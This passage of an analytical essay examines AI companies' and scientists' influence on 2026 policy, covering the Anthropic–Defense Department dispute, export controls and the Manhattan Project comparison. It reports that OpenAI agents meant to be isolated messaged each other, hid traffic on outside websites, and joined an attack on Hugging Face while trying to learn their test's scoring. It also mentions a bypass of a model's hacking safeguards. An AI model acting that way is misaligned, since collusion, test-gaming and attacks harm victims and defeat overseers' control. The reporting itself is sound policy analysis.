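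The administration's wishes mattered at least as much. Vance said at the time that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In June, after Mythos had raised fears about hacking, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the Accord went in the other direction, toward companies policing themselves (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Developers who wanted binding rules had therefore helped the White House produce an alternative to them. This did harm only if Congress would otherwise have acted sooner, and Congress was unlikely to pass anything a few weeks before an election.

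The signatories wanted more than the Accord. On 30 November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

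It is too early to tell whether the companies have kept the Accord, because the first deadlines fall at the end of December. The order of the deadlines is a problem because each company has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may therefore have no standards to check the controls against. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor, reports that officials and companies still haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

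## Defence contracts as a channel of influence

A developer that sells its models to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies has the government as a customer as well as a regulator. The two sides have to agree on what the models may do, so the developer can ask for limits on military AI without waiting for a law. Anthropic tried this and refused to drop two limits when the Trump administration told it to. In February 2026 the administration responded by trying to cut the company off from the whole federal government.

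### How supplying the military could bring influence

People need security clearances to work on secret projects. Officials can tell a developer's cleared staff about problems they couldn't mention to an ordinary lobbyist or to most professors. The staff also see those officials regularly because they install the models and deal with complaints. But the government can revoke a clearance, as it did with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in 1954.

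Officials may also come to depend on a particular model. Analysts who have built their work around Claude can't quickly switch to a rival, so their superiors have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

The most direct influence comes from the contract itself. If a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, sells an army its model on condition that a person approves every target, it has made a rule about AI in war without persuading any legislators. A professor can't make rules this way. The rule is fragile, though, because it covers only Larkfield's model and the army can buy another one.

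### The 2025 agreements

American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer, so the department didn't have to rely on any one supplier.

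Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for everyone else. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

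### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

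Anthropic objected to lawful surveillance because it thought the law had not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records about Americans, too many for its staff to read. A model could read all of them and write a profile of each person, and legislators may not have considered that when they passed the law. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough for a job in which a mistake would kill people.

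The department also had a practical worry, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy.

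Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

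Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

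### The government's response

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

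The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies began removing or suspending Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. That was a far greater threat than losing a $200 million agreement. By the third quarter of the year, Anthropic took in that much about every 26 hours.

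The negotiations still continued in private. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounds close to what Anthropic had asked for. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

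Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. The prohibitions in OpenAI's contract may then only repeat what the law already forbids, in which case OpenAI gave the department what Anthropic wouldn't. If OpenAI's safeguards can stop some lawful uses, the department accepted terms similar to those it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Either way, the deal weakened Anthropic's position, because the department no longer had to accept Claude's limits to have a frontier model. Contractual limits like Anthropic's work much better if every supplier insists on them.

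### The two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against the company on 25 September.

| Subject | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
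|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it didn't think Anthropic wanted to harm anyone. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude once the department had installed it. But the company trained every new version, and the judges thought the military could not keep using old ones forever.

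They also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and had worked with Anthropic to fix the problem.

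The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, and there is some support for each view. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. But Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract clause. Amodei had, however, already published an essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January. A safety-motivated supplier would want both to set limits and to speak publicly about them, and the government acted against Anthropic while it was doing both.

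The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had resisted SB 53, also filed one. Both groups had their own reasons, since their members sell to the government and could face similar treatment.

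Both rulings still stand. Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Defense Department keep Claude out of its own contracts, and contractors must remove it if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

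On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government asked the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the petition because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The petition appears to have still been pending in early December.

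### Renewed contact after Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it offered to help national security customers secure critical software for free. Ten days after the announcement Amodei met senior White House officials, and they discussed working together. Press reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had started using Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a security risk.

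Some civilian agencies might have gone back to Claude without Mythos, because Lin's injunction had already lifted the ban on their using it when Anthropic announced the new model. But the injunction didn't oblige anyone at the White House to meet Amodei. Officials wanted to talk because of what the model could do. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". That distinction allowed the administration to deal with Anthropic on hacking without giving way on the contract.

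### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with safeguards that make it suitable for the general public. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards removed, for a smaller group of users. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

A US official confirmed in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try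 to sort its users by nationality.

The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details, and that officials had described only one narrow method, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American government and others before release, but the government still issued the order.

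The suspension lasted about 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls itself and users began to get the models back on 1 July. No judge had approved the order, and Congress is still debating whether to create a formal power to block models. Mowshowitz, who wants such a power, thinks the improvised order permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

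### Whether a supplier should limit lawful use

Some people think a private company should not restrict what an elected government may lawfully do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that a supplier can criticize the government or decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president who fights a war badly, Amodei can't be voted out. This argument should carry weight with anyone who worries that developers bend the laws they help write, because a company that writes its own rules for the military has even less supervision.

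In his February statement, Anthropic's Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company has no veto over a government that can end the contract. Lin similarly wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic.

The objection is stronger against Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance than against its limit on letting Claude choose targets. A manufacturer that says its product can't yet be trusted to choose targets is giving technical advice, much as an aircraft maker does when it states a maximum load. The surveillance ban was based partly on Claude's tendency to collect more than its users intended, but also on a judgment that existing law was too weak, and Congress normally makes that judgment. Congress had not acted, and a lawful-use clause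 would have let the department rely on the gaps in the law in the meantime.

### Who depended on whom

One reading of 2026 is that a valuable model gave Anthropic bargaining power that lasted even after an open breach with the government. Hegseth considered forcing the company to keep supplying Claude. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a threat, and the White House was talking to Amodei again within two months. An advocacy group that defied the president would probably not have received the same treatment.

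But Anthropic never got the department to accept its two limits in a new agreement. It gained access and some goodwill from the renewed contact, and supplied much of the help without charge. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which would be much broader restrictions than the two limits described in the court record.

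Those facts better support the other reading, that the state set the terms. The government had other suppliers, and it could switch off Anthropic's best public model with a letter. But its power had limits, because a court stopped the widest ban and Anthropic never accepted the clause. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it earned most of its money elsewhere. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have found refusing much harder.

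The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also undermines the idea that the military's dependence on a supplier gives that supplier leverage. If the military relies on a model and its maker can shape the next version, the court allows the secretary to treat this as a security risk and exclude the maker. The more the military needs a model, the easier it is for the secretary to justify excluding a supplier that insists on conditions.

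Even complete success would have achieved only part of what the seat-at-the-table argument promises. Keeping unreliable AI away from weapons relates to the risk of losing control of it, but domestic surveillance mainly concerns civil liberties. Anthropic's refusal also applies only to Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

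## What outside scientists achieved, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built some of the world's best models and still couldn't get the Defense Department to accept two limits on their use. How bad that failure looks depends on what people who don't build models achieved over the same period. Outside scientists have had plenty of access to politicians since 2023, but like developers, they had influence only if they changed a government decision.

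### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, along with thousands of others. Elon Musk also signed, though he was setting up xAI at the time. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

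The letter did get a response from several members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. In April they wrote that they shared some of its concerns and asked for an international summit. Britain hosted one that November, but nobody has shown that the letter was the reason.

The statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May has a better claim. Its one sentence called reducing that risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. But the signatories included the executives Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis as well as the professors Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Sunak had met the three executives six days before the statement came out. The professors' support made the warning hard to dismiss as marketing, and the executives' support made it hard to dismiss as an attack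 on the industry. Nobody can say whether either group alone would have been enough.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill for a permanent ban. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. They also proposed a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

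A developer is unlikely to have given them the idea, since Amodei opposes a ban, which would threaten every frontier company's business. The statement may have helped, but so may the attack on Hugging Face that summer, and the bill hasn't passed.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell before the Senate

On 25 July 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned a developer, Amodei, and two professors, Bengio and Russell, at the same hearing, so the developer and the professors can be compared directly. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

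Amodei had evidence the others lacked, because Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that current models could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and Amodei thought models might fill in all of them within two or three years. He had already briefed government officials and said they found the results "disquieting".

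Unlike the professors, he also faced questions about his company's funding. Senator Josh Hawley spent most of his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million for at least 10%. Hawley asked whether Google might use Anthropic's technology to hold people's attention and sell them things.

The table lists the main requests and what had become of them by early December 2026.

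| Request | Who supported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Amodei proposed them; Bengio and Russell backed outside audits or tests | No federal law requires them |
| Keep chips and models from adversaries | Amodei | Chip controls predated the hearing; the government has since loosened and tightened them |
| Licenses for AI developers | Bengio and Russell | No federal law requires them |
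| A kill switch, and recall of models that break the rules | Russell; Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall models | Kill-switch bills in 2026, none passed |
| As much spending on safety as on capabilities | Bengio | Congress has not provided it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | All three, when the chair suggested it | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |

Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework for AI legislation. It included a licensing regime run by an independent body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) adds that the framework would have let people sue AI companies and used export controls against hostile countries.

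Bengio doesn't have a strong claim to the framework's licenses, nor Amodei to its export controls. Blumenthal had listed licensing in his opening statement, before any witness spoke. Altman had suggested a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May, and in June the head of CSET, the Georgetown research center that studied chip controls, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. Export controls on chips had been in force since 2022. Blumenthal and Hawley already wanted to let people sue, and the witnesses only nodded when Blumenthal raised it. The framework didn't become law.

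Russell's kill switch proposal looks better in hindsight because it addressed the right danger. In his 2023 testimony, he called for a law that would force developers to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran did not introduce a kill switch bill until July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

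Blumenthal also told the witnesses that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen". Four months earlier, Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter calling for a pause, but neither asked for one in his opening remarks. They may have thought it pointless, or wanted to give senators something they could use. Either way, they didn't ask for everything they wanted, even though they had no company to protect.

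### Advocacy groups and experts as authors of bills

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a detailed California bill on catastrophic risk from AI. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside organization that brings an idea to a legislator, helps write the text and finds witnesses to support it. The bill came less than a year after the center published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, might have written one without the sponsors, but no developer has a comparable claim to have started a bill that reached a governor's desk.

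According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version of the bill that legislators considered in June 2024 would have created a five-member board to oversee frontier models. The AI industry and academia would each have had one seat, so building models would not have earned extra seats, at least on paper.

That August, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The committee's analysis had used the same phrase seven weeks earlier. They wanted a stricter law than Anthropic did, but there is little evidence that they changed any votes, and Newsom vetoed the bill despite their support.

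Outside experts had much more effect on SB 53. Wiener introduced it in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of Newsom's expert group recommending more transparency, he added requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The evidence for the experts' influence is about as good as the evidence for Anthropic's influence on SB 1047, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, became law.

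The experts' success had limits. Newsom chose them himself, so he could partly decide what advice he got. Some of the group's ideas also resembled frameworks that developers had already published. Still, none of the group's leaders had to build a frontier model to change the bill.

The independent chairs who drafted the EU's code had even more direct control over a text, though they too had to work within a law that politicians had already passed.

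### International panels and government institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main scientific project to come out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report summarizes evidence about what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend particular policies. This gives governments more reason to trust it, but they can also accept all of its findings and do nothing. The first edition had no visible effect on the Paris summit's statement.

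The UN has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel writes an annual summary of the evidence that is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Outsiders don't deserve all the credit for the panel, because a UN advisory group recommended it in 2024 and one of that group's two chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. Creating the panel was a real decision, but it is hard to find a decision on frontier AI that has since followed from its work.

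Scientists who join government institutes get closer to power. Britain's institute began as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Sunak's government appointed him in June 2023, two months after he warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute. He had led safety research at OpenAI before founding the organization that METR grew out of.

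These institutes can test models before release, which no letter or report can do. But they can test only what companies give them, and a new government can change their purpose. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025.

### METR's report on the Hugging Face attack

METR has influenced policy by devising the scaling policies that developers adopted and California later wrote into law, and by investigating what developers' models do.

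In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. Without METR, politicians would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account of its own agents.

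Two weeks later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. WLRN reports that the bill would ask a federal standards agency for ways to identify and control AI agents. Senate leaders of both parties also reopened talks about older AI bills, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report based partly on NBC News.

METR's numbers probably made the attack harder to play down, but the attack itself prompted most of this activity. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill a month before METR's report.

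### Hinton's briefing

On 16 September 2026 Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress. The speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. If the briefing had changed a decision, nearly all the credit could have gone to people outside the companies.

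Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". He thought Congress had about a year, or slightly more, to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

Sanders had invited both parties, but SBS reports that almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species deserved serious attention, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

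That same day, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced models, which the companies themselves would control. Any one senator could block the request by objecting, and Rand Paul did. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analyzing prescriptions, and suggested a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

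The briefing didn't change any known decision. Sanders had already announced his ban on 3 September, so Hinton didn't persuade him to propose it. The timing was also poor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Congress's chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". The Democrats who listened to Hinton will be in the majority from January, so the briefing could still matter.

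### The paper with developers' scientists

Twelve days later, Hinton, Bengio and more than a dozen other researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

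The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over research work and help build better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Because a company can run many copies of a model at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then happen in months, which the paper calls an intelligence explosion. This might not happen if chips run short, if some research tasks are hard to automate, or if each new discovery takes more work than the last.

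Chan and colleagues recommend that governments do three things:

- **Watch it.** Put auditors inside frontier companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.
- **Control its speed.** Set safety requirements, limit how quickly capabilities can grow, and monitor dangerous experiments so that someone can stop them.
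- **Prepare for it.** Write emergency plans before an explosion starts, because there may be no time to write them afterwards.

In November Representative Lori Trahan expanded her planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. These requirements closely match the paper's first recommendation. But Amodei had been promoting embedded evaluators since September. Clark works with Amodei and helped write the paper, so the paper and Amodei could easily have influenced each other.

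The paper is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute over building. Hinton and Bengio gained support from people inside the companies who understood the technology, while the backing of two famous professors made the company scientists' warning look less like advertising. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, so politicians who prefer to hear that the danger is exaggerated can still cite a distinguished scientist.

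### Dependence on companies and their investors

Outsiders often need companies' data to make their case. Chan and colleagues' most striking figures came from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper. Outside scientists such as Hinton could not have measured that share themselves.

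Companies can also withdraw their help. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that he had negotiated with a large social media platform for three years for access to data, and that the company then backed out. When he told an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, he learned that about nine other people had told the official the same story. An AI developer could do the same to an inconvenient evaluator unless a law required access.

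Outsiders sometimes find things that a company has not disclosed. In September 2026, Stan reports, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more websites, none of which had been disclosed. But these traces were on the public internet, and they would have been much harder to find if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own computers.

Some outsiders also have financial ties to the industry. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic too. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead California's expert group, runs an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The economist Anton Korinek listed two affiliations on the September paper, the University of Virginia and Anthropic. These ties don't show that any of them gave dishonest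 advice, and their interests differ. But the ties weaken the simple contrast between companies that have a financial stake in AI and experts who don't.

At the 2023 hearing, Bengio said academics were "not perfect" but still a good yardstick, because many have no commercial ties and they have reputations to protect. They also have much less money than AI companies. Russell estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AGI, a rate about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget.

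SB 53 might help a little. It kept Wiener's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. A group of 14 people would design the cluster. Four would come from universities and national laboratories and three from labor unions, with no seats reserved for developers. But the plan takes effect only if legislators fund it, and even a large public cluster wouldn't let professors examine a model that a company keeps private.

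## What happened to the influence of the Manhattan Project scientists

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the secret Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists understood the weapon better than anyone in government, and many tried to influence how the United States used it. If building a dangerous technology gives people influence over how it is used, these scientists should have had that influence.

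People often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. According to Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have described AI's risks in nuclear terms, and some researchers treat histories of the project as required reading.

### Persuading governments to build

Some of the scientists' greatest influence came before they had built anything. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, with the help of Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and a letter signed by Albert Einstein. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes three slow years that followed under a badly run committee, whose head had filed away a British report on how to make a bomb. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American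 physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the US government for a much larger effort. The government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three.

Those scientists were asking for a weapon in wartime, whereas Niels Bohr, who was almost as famous as Einstein, asked for restraint. He met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) recount that Churchill wanted him confined, or at least warned that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Ord thinks Bohr had won Roosevelt over before Churchill blocked the plan. He also thinks the plan would have risked little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets.

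### The advice of June 1945

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee also met executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. By early June the committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

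On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the Allied nations. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control the bomb. It would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, and if no agreement was possible, it would start an arms race that the United States should delay to lengthen its lead. The scientists estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

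Their foresight didn't get them a hearing. When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save, and it is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". Army censors later inked out some of the report's sentences, including a warning that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

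The Scientific Panel had the access that Franck lacked. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power, though they had just given advice on those problems. Franck's group had made a similar disclaimer but thought their knowledge obliged them to speak anyway.

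The Panel agreed with a decision the committee had already made, so its advice on using the bomb is no evidence of influence. A better test is its first recommendation, to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and ask how they could cooperate. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He didn't say it was atomic or ask for suggestions.

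Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer, who had signed the Panel's advice only a few weeks earlier, told him scientists had no business meddling in politics. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that Szilard had to send the petition through official channels. Groves held it until August, Stimson's office filed it, and Truman never saw it.
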